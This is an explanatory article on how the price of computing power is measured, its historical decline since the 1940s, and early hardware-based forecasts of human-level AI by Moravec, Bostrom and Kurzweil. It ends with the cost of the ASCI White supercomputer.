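# The falling cost of computing power and its use in forecasts of AI training compute

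## How computing power and its price are measured

The price of computing power is the cost of carrying out a given amount of arithmetic by machine. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) traced the cost of calculation back to clerks working with pencil and paper. He estimated that, after inflation, a calculation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost in 1850. Almost all of that fall came after the mid-1940s, in the era of electronic computers.

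The falling price of computing power matters for AI forecasts because building a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and a fixed budget buys more arithmetic as the price drops. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes hardware price-performance as the function that converts a developer's dollars into operations. A forecaster needs to know how many operations a dollar buys today and how fast that number is growing. Published estimates differ by large factors, often because they are based on different operations, prices or machines.

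### Operations, speed and precision

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^18 FLOP in 1,000 seconds. The usual prefixes are giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18), each three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the last. Many authors write "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the work, which are easy to confuse.

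Older studies often measure computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any order that a program gives to a processor, including moving or comparing numbers, so MIPS covers much more than floating-point arithmetic. A processor with 100 million clock ticks per second that needs two ticks per instruction runs at 50 MIPS. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, is rated at one MIPS. Nordhaus estimates that it is about 150 million times as fast as a person calculating by hand. MIPS came into general use only in the 1980s, according to Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). Ratings for the earliest machines are reconstructed from details such as addition time and memory size.

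The choice of unit matters greatly over long periods. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of earlier studies, found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s, and FLOP/s per dollar roughly every 7.7 years. Over seventy years, the first rate gives a 10^14-fold increase and the second an increase of about 10^9-fold.

Precision is the number of bits a machine uses to store each number. Scientific computing has long used 64 bits, while AI developers have moved towards 16 and 8, because shorter numbers take less memory and a chip of a given size can process more of them per second. A chip's speed rating therefore depends on the precision used. According to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip reaches about 990 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, some 15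 times its ordinary 32-bit speed. Part of that gain comes from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers, though integer operations are not floating-point operations.

Which of two chips offers more computing per dollar can depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI found that one gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, offered the most 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, but another, Nvidia's RTX 4090, offered about ten times as much 4-bit integer arithmetic per dollar as the Radeon.

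### Peak ratings and the TOP500

A peak rating is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. It can be calculated without running a program, and it sets an upper limit on how fast any program can run on the machine. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2 processor, which has a clock rate of 1.5 gigahertz and can finish four floating-point operations per cycle, for a peak of 6 gigaFLOP/s.

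LINPACK, by contrast, measures the speed a machine achieves when solving a large, dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers by this score twice a year since June 1993, and lists the score (Rmax) beside the theoretical peak (Rpeak). The two measures can rank machines differently. In TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine came first with 2,198 petaFLOP/s out of a peak of 2,736, or 80 percent. El Capitan in California has a higher peak, 2,821 petaFLOP/s, but came second because it scored 1,809, or 64 percent.

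LINPACK is a favourable test because the problem is very regular and operators may choose its size to suit their machine. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* warns that the score does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can". On other jobs, processors spend more time waiting for data, so utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real job achieves, is lower. Epoch AI cites utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for common supercomputer work and 20 to 70 percent for AI training.

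Most AI training now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. A model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The total number of operations is the training compute, which is measured in FLOP. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

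### Three prices for the same machine

The simplest measure is the purchase price per FLOP/s. Studies usually report the inverse, price-performance, which is the FLOP/s that one dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this measure using peak 32-bit speed and purchase prices, and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The figure is easy to collect, but it doesn't measure the cost of performing a given amount of computation.

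The cost per operation adds up everything an owner spends over the machine's life, including power, buildings and staff, and divides it by the work the machine does in that time:

cost per operation = total cost / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds in service)

A hypothetical machine has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and costs $20 million. Power, space and staff cost another $2 million a year for five years, for a total of $30 million. Allowing for repairs, it runs for 1.5 × 10^8 seconds over that period, at an average of 40 percent of peak speed. It performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.5 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^22 operations, so each one costs $5 × 10^-16, and a dollar buys 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A training run of 10^21 FLOP would cost $500,000. Counting only the purchase price and assuming peak speed for the same running time would give about $133,000.

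The cost of an operation depends heavily on utilisation. If the same machine ran jobs at 5 percent of peak, an operation would cost $4 × 10^-15; at 70 percent it would cost less than $3 × 10^-16.

The third price is the rent per hour. Suppose a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet) charges $1,440 an hour for the invented machine. At 40 percent utilisation, the machine performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so each operation costs the customer $10^-15, twice what it costs the owner. The difference has to cover the provider's profit and the hours when nobody rents the machine.

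These prices differ widely in practice. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy. They put the cost of the training run at $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. Both figures are reasonable measures of what GPT-4 cost. The first is what a newcomer would have had to raise, and the second is closer to what the run used up. Pricing training runs at public cloud rates instead gave figures about twice as high, on average, as their own estimates. They think cloud rates overstate the cost for large developers, who mostly own their hardware or rent it under private agreements.

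Each study also has to assume how many years a machine lasts and how heavily it is used. Nordhaus counted operating costs, interest at 10 percent a year and depreciation at another 10 percent, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, or about 40 hours a week. A data centre that runs around the clock uses its machines for more than four times as many hours, so his assumption would overstate the cost of its computing. Epoch AI instead spreads a chip's release price over two years. Such assumptions affect the level of a price series but not its rate of decline, as long as they fit early and late machines equally well.

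### Converting growth rates

Different authors express the same growth in price-performance as an annual percentage, a doubling time or the time it takes to grow tenfold. If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, it grows by a factor of (1 + g)^t in t years. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, and the time to grow tenfold is ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

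| Time for a factor of ten | Annual growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Annual fall in price | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 78% | 1.2 years | 44% | 100,000-fold |
| 7.7 years | 35% | 2.3 years | 26% | about 400-fold |
| 12 years | 21% | 3.6 years | 17% | about 46-fold |

All three rows have counterparts in the AI Impacts survey. It reports that a tenfold increase took about four years in the quarter century before 2015, 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar since the 1940s, and 10 to 16 years for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017. More recently, Epoch AI (2026) reports that the performance an average dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. By the formulas above, performance per dollar at that rate doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold every 5.8 years.

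A given rate of growth in computing per dollar corresponds to a different percentage fall in price. When computing per dollar grows by 100 percent a year, the price of computing falls by 50 percent. Some economists instead report logarithmic rates, ln(1 + g), where g is the ordinary rate of change, because these have the same size in both directions. Nordhaus does this, so a rate of 69 percent in his tables means a doubling every year.

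### Inflation

A dollar in 1960 bought far more bread or labour than a dollar today, so comparing sticker prices understates how much cheaper computing has become. Restating every price in the dollars of a single year corrects this. The correction matters most when progress is slow. If general prices rise by 3 percent a year, a real tenfold fall in the price of computing every 4 years appears as a tenfold fall every 4.2 years in unadjusted dollars, while one that really takes 12 years appears to take 14.

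The measured fall in the price of computing also depends on what it is compared with. Nordhaus's factor of seven trillion is relative to the general price level. Relative to wages, which rose faster than prices, the factor for the same machines is 73 trillion. The wage-based figure measures how much cheaper a machine's calculation has become relative to an hour of a person's time.

### Which machines to count

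The price per operation can fall at different rates for the best-value, the fastest and the typical computers on the market. In the 1960s, buyers spoke of Grosch's law, which held that performance rose with the square of cost. A computer at twice the price would be four times as fast, so each operation would cost half as much. Among recent GPUs, the more expensive ones have often given less performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that GPUs used for AI gave fewer 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar than other GPUs, although a cheap gaming card may lack the fast connections that a large cluster needs.

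The measured trend also depends on which GPUs are counted. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, using 32-bit speeds. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs, every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month, and every 2.07 years for the models AI researchers used. The last figure rests on only 26 chips and does not differ significantly from the overall trend. It may partly reflect AI laboratories becoming more selective buyers, in which case it would be a poor guide to progress in hardware.

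The speed of the fastest machine doesn't show whether computing has become cheaper, because its buyers may simply be spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold. A single chip's performance per dollar can also differ from the average across all purchases. Google's TPU v6e offers more performance per dollar than the average chip sold, but most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high.

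### Moore's law

People often use "Moore's law" to mean any improvement in computing power or its price. Strictly, it concerns only the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, that fit on a chip. This number has doubled roughly every two years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, stress that the law is "not directly about performance". The processors in their benchmark data became about a hundred times faster after 2000, whereas doubling every two years would have made them around 2,000 times faster. One reason is that after about 2004, engineers could no longer double the transistors on a chip without raising its power consumption, and heat limited clock speeds.

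On AI chips, speed has grown faster than the number of transistors, though both have taken more than two years to double. In Epoch AI's data, transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years and peak 32-bit speed every 2.3 years, and the move to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic increased speed further.

Price-performance also depends on what the manufacturer charges. A new chip can have more transistors and run faster, but if its price rises as fast as its speed, a buyer gets no more computing per dollar. Pilz and colleagues attribute only part of the improvement in price-performance to rising transistor density, and also credit specialised chip design. Forecasts that start from Moore's law need separate estimates of how transistor counts affect speed and how speed relates to price.

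## The cost of computing before 2000 and the first forecasts of machine intelligence

Researchers reconstructed the price record before 2000 by gathering the prices and specifications of old machines, converting each machine's speed into a common unit and dividing it by the machine's cost. In the first version of his study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus found that computer power had grown by 55 percent a year since 1940, or about tenfold every five years. By then, several writers had extended similar trends to predict the year when a computer would match the human brain.

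### How Nordhaus built the series

A mechanical adding machine and a personal computer have almost no tasks in common, so Nordhaus linked them through a chain of measures. For machines built before about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For early electronic computers, he used formulas by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kenneth Knight of the RAND research institute. Moravec's formula divides the information a machine handles in one operation by the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Knight's also includes the time spent on input and output, and he calibrated it to the performance of real machines. For later computers, Nordhaus used benchmark suites, which time a machine on jobs such as compressing files and playing chess. He measured all the machines relative to a person calculating by hand, who needs about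 seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

Raw MIPS would have been an unreliable measure here because it counts every instruction equally, even though dividing two numbers takes much more work than moving one. In the 2002 revision of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus likens the measure to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed.

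Errors could also build up along the chained index. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed 1 trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. By Moravec's formula, the timings made the computer 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person, close to the index's figure of 4.1 × 10^11, though the check covers only simple arithmetic. The data are weakest before 1945. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 early technologies.

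The collection grew from 187 devices in 2002 to 253 in Nordhaus's final 2007 version. The table shows his logarithmic rates for each period converted to ordinary annual growth.

| Period | Annual growth in computing per dollar | Time for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | centuries |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 years |
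| 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 years |

The average since 1945 is 57 percent a year, close to the 2001 figure, but growth varied widely between decades. A forecaster who extended the trend of 1975 to 1985 would have expected a thousandfold gain to take 32 years, compared with nine years using the trend of the next decade. The 2001 version put the slow period somewhat earlier, with growth under 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent after 1980, according to AI Impacts. Nordhaus could not determine the timing or cause of the slowdown.

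AI Impacts also noticed that the price axis of a chart in the 2001 version seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. An error of this kind shifts the whole line without changing its slope, so the growth rates are unaffected, but a forecast that took its starting price from the chart would be badly wrong.

Official statistics show prices falling more slowly. The US government's price index for personal computers fell by a logarithmic 29 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computer power fell by 58 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. The government's method prices a computer's components and features, whereas Nordhaus priced the computations. Much of a computer's price also pays for things that do no computing. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809 and its processor $218. Disks, ports, software and assembly made up the rest, and Nordhaus thought it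 unlikely that their prices had fallen as fast.

### Which estimates are independent

Nordhaus's growth rate agrees with several others, partly because the studies share data. AI Impacts compared four efforts in 2015:

| Series | Main source of data | Measure | Time for a factor of ten, long run | Time for a factor of ten, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | Moravec | standard operations | about 5 years | about 4 years |
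| Rieber and Muehlhauser (2014) | Koh and Magee, mostly from Moravec | MIPS | about 5 years | about 4 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | John McCallum | MIPS | 5.6 years (5.3 to 5.9) | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | John McCallum | FLOP/s on LINPACK | 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2) | no estimate |
| Wikipedia | various, often uncited | FLOP/s | about 4 years | about 3 years |

The first two series both go back to Moravec. Koh and Magee took most of their MIPS data from him and added some of their own, and Rieber and Muehlhauser extended the result to 2014. Their agreement with Nordhaus on five years is therefore weak confirmation. Nordhaus wrote in 2002 that Moravec's data had little documentation and some errors, so he went back to the original sources. This check would correct wrong prices, but it doesn't provide an independent sample of machines.

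Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated their rates in a 2008 roadmap for emulating a brain on a computer. They used McCallum's processor price data, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's. Their estimate of 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 5.9, is the best outside check on Nordhaus's first version. It is a weaker check on his last version, because by 2007 he was also using McCallum's data.

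The Wikipedia table lists hardware that could deliver one gigaFLOP/s and its price at various dates. For years when no single machine was fast enough, the price is for several machines that together reach that speed. AI Impacts calls the table "dubious". Many entries lack citations, and the citations often lack detail. AI Impacts spent about half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of the prices it had found itself, and could not. The table has only two entries before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had data on hundreds of machines from that period, so AI Impacts used their data for its long-run rate for FLOP/s per dollar.

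The sources disagree about whether computing was getting cheaper before 1940. Rieber and Muehlhauser's data suggest a tenfold gain every 20 years, while Nordhaus's first version shows a slight decline. In Moravec's chart of 150 machines, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the speed of calculation rises a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus puts the increase at perhaps tenfold. If Moravec is right, progress seems to have accelerated throughout the century, and a forecaster might expect it to keep accelerating. Nordhaus's figures show a sudden break around 1944, followed by decades of fast and slow progress in no clear order.

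### Moravec's calculation

The early forecasts of machine intelligence all use much the same argument. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs, chooses a price that someone would pay for a machine of that speed, and extends the trend in computing prices to the year when such a machine would sell for that price.

Moravec made several versions of this forecast, which he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at about 10^12 operations per second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that speed in ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In *Mind Children* (1988), he raised the estimate to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In *Robot*, a decade later,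 he raised it to 10^14 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. The required speed per dollar rose a hundredfold between the two books, but the date hardly moved because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the full calculation. He starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

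10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by this factor gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. *Mind Children* had scaled up by the number of neurons instead. Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and that change accounts for the tenfold increase.

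Moravec saw support for his estimate in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the match was equally consistent with a brain a hundred times as powerful and an efficiency of 1/3,000.

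The price threshold was $1,000. Moravec reasoned that nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. According to Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, Apple's new iBook laptop cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, which is roughly 300 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes a further factor of about 330,000, or 18.3 doublings. Moravec's own history of computing contains three doubling times, and each leads to a different year:

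| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | after the Second World War | 2036 |
| 18 months | the 1980s | 2027 |
| 12 months | the late 1990s | 2017 |

His published forecast was the 2020s. Even if the brain needs ten times as many operations as he estimated, the date moves only three to seven years later. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this tolerance for error, but the argument fails if the estimate is off by a factor of a billion rather than ten.

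### Bostrom and Kurzweil

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's figure as a lower limit and estimated an upper limit by counting the signals passing between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), each carrying about 100 signals a second. Bostrom assumed 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second.

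Bostrom used the fastest supercomputer of the day instead of a cheap computer. In December 1997 it performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines. He also doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond about 15 years, so by his own standard the trend could not support the 2015 to 2024 forecast.

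The lower limit depends on knowing how to replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with short, efficient programs. Bostrom pointed out that engineers might learn to do this only after they had built a whole artificial brain. In that case, the first artificial brain would need computing power closer to the upper limit.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, a 1999 article in Scientific American, he reported that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 of computing to match it in about twenty years.

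Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the general theory that technological progress speeds itself up. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) lists his forecasts that a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. One cent would buy the capacity of one brain in 2037 and of all brains in 2059. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, repeats both dates for one brain, with 10^16 calculations per second as the target.

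Kurzweil's dates imply that the computing power a dollar buys grows 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2037, doubling every ten months, and grows slightly faster after that. In the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data, 1985 to 1995, it doubled every 11 months, and growth then slowed. Kurzweil's forecast therefore required several consecutive decades of faster growth than in any decade on record.

### How the hardware dates turned out

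Bostrom's dates for supercomputers held up well. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which passed his lower limit within his range of dates. Supercomputers have since passed his upper limit too. LineShine, which led the June 2026 TOP500 list, scored about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than twenty times that limit.

By 2009, Moravec thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990. Katja Grace of AI Impacts quotes him in a review of brain-hardware forecasts (Grace, 2015). Home computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and he expected it to take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the human brain. Going from 300 MIPS to 10,000 in ten years is a doubling every two years, the slowest of his three rates. Grace knew of no evidence for a general slowdown and found that prices in 2015 were close to his original forecast.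 Coyle and Hampton also find that the cost of computation did not start falling more slowly until the mid-2010s.

By its rated speed, a $999 graphics card passed Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS in the decade he had named, even before allowing for inflation since 1998. The card was the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, released in December 2022, the gaming card that came first in Epoch AI's comparison of 32-bit speed per dollar. AMD rated it at about 61 teraFLOP/s, or 6.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Moravec's target corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, by a conversion that Grace takes from Sandberg and Bostrom. The comparison favors the card, because the price excludes the computer it needs, and its rating is a peak for one kind of highly parallel arithmetic, whereas Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose machine.

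Kurzweil's target for 2023 was much higher, at 10^16, and the same card falls short of it by a factor of about 160. Computing per dollar would take almost 13 years to grow that much at 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips since 2023. Counting less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap.

The forecast date depends as much on the price chosen as on the trend. Grace could not see why Moravec had chosen $1,000. A machine that costs $1,000 and works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than a person. She estimated that a machine that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million over three years. Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million makes the forecast date more than a decade earlier.

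### What the argument leaves out

Grace also estimated the hourly cost of matching the brain's computing at 2015 prices, using several estimates of how much computing the brain does. Three of these come from Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain by reproducing the firing of each neuron, the electrical activity inside neurons, or the chemistry of the cell. The last column is based on prices falling tenfold every four years.

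| Brain estimate | Operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 | Cost falls to $100 an hour in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Firing neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Cell chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10^11. Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's job, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the power needed to copy the brain's workings at a given level of detail. Price data can't show which estimate to use. A slower fall in prices would also spread the dates further apart. If prices fell tenfold every 7.7 years, the date for simulating firing neurons would move from 2027 to 2038, and the date for simulating cell chemistry would move from 2055 to 2092.

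The basic calculation also omits training, because an operations-per-second figure covers only the computing needed to run a finished mind. A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 6 × 10^22 in its first 20 years, and a $1,000 machine of the same speed would need 20 years to do as much. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec proposed that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. Such a computer could perform 20 years of operations in about a week. This assumes that a program learns as much from each operation as a child does, which his retina comparison can't establish. Ajeya Cotra's later "biological anchors" forecasts therefore estimate training compute directly.

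The most common objection is that a computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right software, and no one can predict from hardware prices when that software will exist. Kurzweil acknowledged in the Edge interview that people disputed the software more than the hardware. He expected engineers to base the software on an understanding of how the brain works. Bostrom proposed the same approach, arguing that the brain seems to rely much more on a few general learning rules than on detailed inborn wiring. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

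Moravec replied that hardware had been limiting the software. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers got almost none of the gain. They cut their spending per machine as fast as prices fell, moving from supercomputers that cost around $10 million in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each of these machines ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain on his scale. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars across the country. Chess programs had continued to run on the largest machines, because companies wanted the publicity, and had kept improving.

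The history explains why 30 years of disappointing results were little guide to what faster machines could do. It is much weaker evidence that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Moravec himself credits progress in chess to a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. He also allowed for a delay in *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after his forecast date for the necessary hardware.

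After checking the price record, Grace wrote that if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power were right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution would have begun by 2015. It had not, so either the brain needs more computing than he thought or software was a serious obstacle. The price record is not enough to tell which. Bostrom had also become more cautious by then. In his 2005 postscript he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, although the hardware had arrived on schedule, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

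Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that software will lag behind hardware, and that researchers will find the missing ideas when enough computing to run a human-level program is already cheap and plentiful. Many copies could then run almost at once, and the change would be more abrupt than if hardware had been the last obstacle.

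## ASCI White and the price of a teraflop, 1996 to 2003

ASCI White was an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. It cost the US Department of Energy $110 million and was the fastest computer in the world from November 2000 until 2002. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a faster machine out of Apple desktop computers for $5.2 million. The twentyfold difference in price came partly from three years of progress and partly from features that speed ratings don't measure.

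### Why the department bought the machines

The United States carried out its last underground nuclear test in September 1992. President George H. W. Bush then suspended testing, and Bill Clinton extended the moratorium. The directors of the weapons laboratories still had to tell the president every year whether the weapons were safe and would work. By 2004, almost all of the weapons would be at least 20 years old, which was their typical design lifetime, according to *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000), an article in Livermore's magazine *S&TR*. Most of the scientists with experience of live tests would also have reached retirement age by then. The Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to simulate the weapons on computers instead of testing them.

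In 1994, two Livermore scientists calculated how fast a computer this would require. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), an official history of the programme, reproduces their reasoning. A two-dimensional simulation of one stage in the explosion of a weapon's primary, or trigger, took 500 hours on a Cray YMP, a supercomputer of the time. Studying the effects of ageing required three dimensions, which would take 1,000 times as long, or 57 years. Replacing rules of thumb taken from old tests with more accurate physics would add more computation. The scientists concluded that the programme needed 100 teraFLOP/s.

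The department wanted that speed by 2004, sooner than normal progress would deliver it. ASCI therefore connected thousands of processors that manufacturers already sold in commercial computers.

### Red, Blue Pacific and White

Intel built the first machine, ASCI Red, for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. In December 1996 it became the first computer to exceed one teraFLOP/s on LINPACK. New processors and memory in 1999 raised its peak speed from 1.8 to 3.2 teraFLOP/s.

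IBM's Blue Pacific, which went to Livermore in 1998, had a higher peak but was less unified. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, recounts that IBM fell behind on the hardware it had promised and substituted a slower processor. IBM's largest switch could not connect enough of these processors to reach three teraFLOP/s, so the company built three machines of 1.3 teraFLOP/s each and joined them with a slower link. The link was fast enough for LINPACK, and the combined machine came second on the TOP500 list. It was too slow for a weapons simulation that used all three parts, so for its main purpose Livermore had three separate 1.3 teraFLOP/s computers rather than the single 3.9 teraFLOP/s machine in the ranking.

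In late 1999, Blue Pacific completed the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary. The job took more than 20 days on 1,024 processors and needed about 300 gigabytes of memory, when a typical desktop computer had a tenth of a gigabyte.

White followed in 2000, under an option that Livermore had asked IBM to include in the Blue Pacific contract. It had 8,192 processors in 512 nodes, each a group of 16 processors sharing one memory. Every processor ran at 375 megahertz and could finish four floating-point operations per cycle, so the peak was

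8,192 × 375 × 10^6 × 4 = 1.23 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 12.3 teraFLOP/s.

The machine weighed 106 tons and travelled to Livermore in 28 trucks. It used three megawatts of electricity and needed another three for cooling.

White's listed LINPACK score rose from 4,938 gigaFLOP/s in November 2000 (TOP500, 2000) to 7,226 the following June (TOP500, 2001). McCoy and colleagues write that White reached the higher score once it was fully assembled, although the November list already gives its processor count as the full 8,192.

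| Machine and date of score | Processors | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | LINPACK (teraFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, after its upgrade | 9,632 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 74% |
| Blue Pacific | 5,808 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 56% |
| White, November 2000 | 8,192 | 12.3 | 4.9 | 40% |
| White, June 2001 | 8,192 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 59% |

### What a gigaFLOP/s cost

IBM's original contract for White, awarded in 1998, was worth $85 million. Extra memory and disks and a two-year maintenance contract brought the total to $110 million, according to Route Fifty's launch report, *Lab's speedster paces at a rate of 12.3 TFLOPS*. Dividing $110 million by the peak speed gives about $8,950 per gigaFLOP/s. Using the LINPACK score of June 2001 instead gives $15,200, and using the first score gives $22,300. The original contract price divided by the peak speed gives $6,900, so the price per gigaFLOP/s of the same computer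 can differ by a factor of more than three.

The choice between peak and LINPACK speed also affects how White compares with Japan's Earth Simulator, which succeeded it at the top of the TOP500 list. The Earth Simulator used specialised vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. TOP500 lists it at 35,860 gigaFLOP/s on LINPACK, or 88 percent of its peak of 40,960. McCoy and colleagues put its cost at about $600 million, including the building, though other estimates are nearer $400 million. At $600 million, it cost $14,600 per gigaFLOP/s of peak speed, which makes White look much cheaper.

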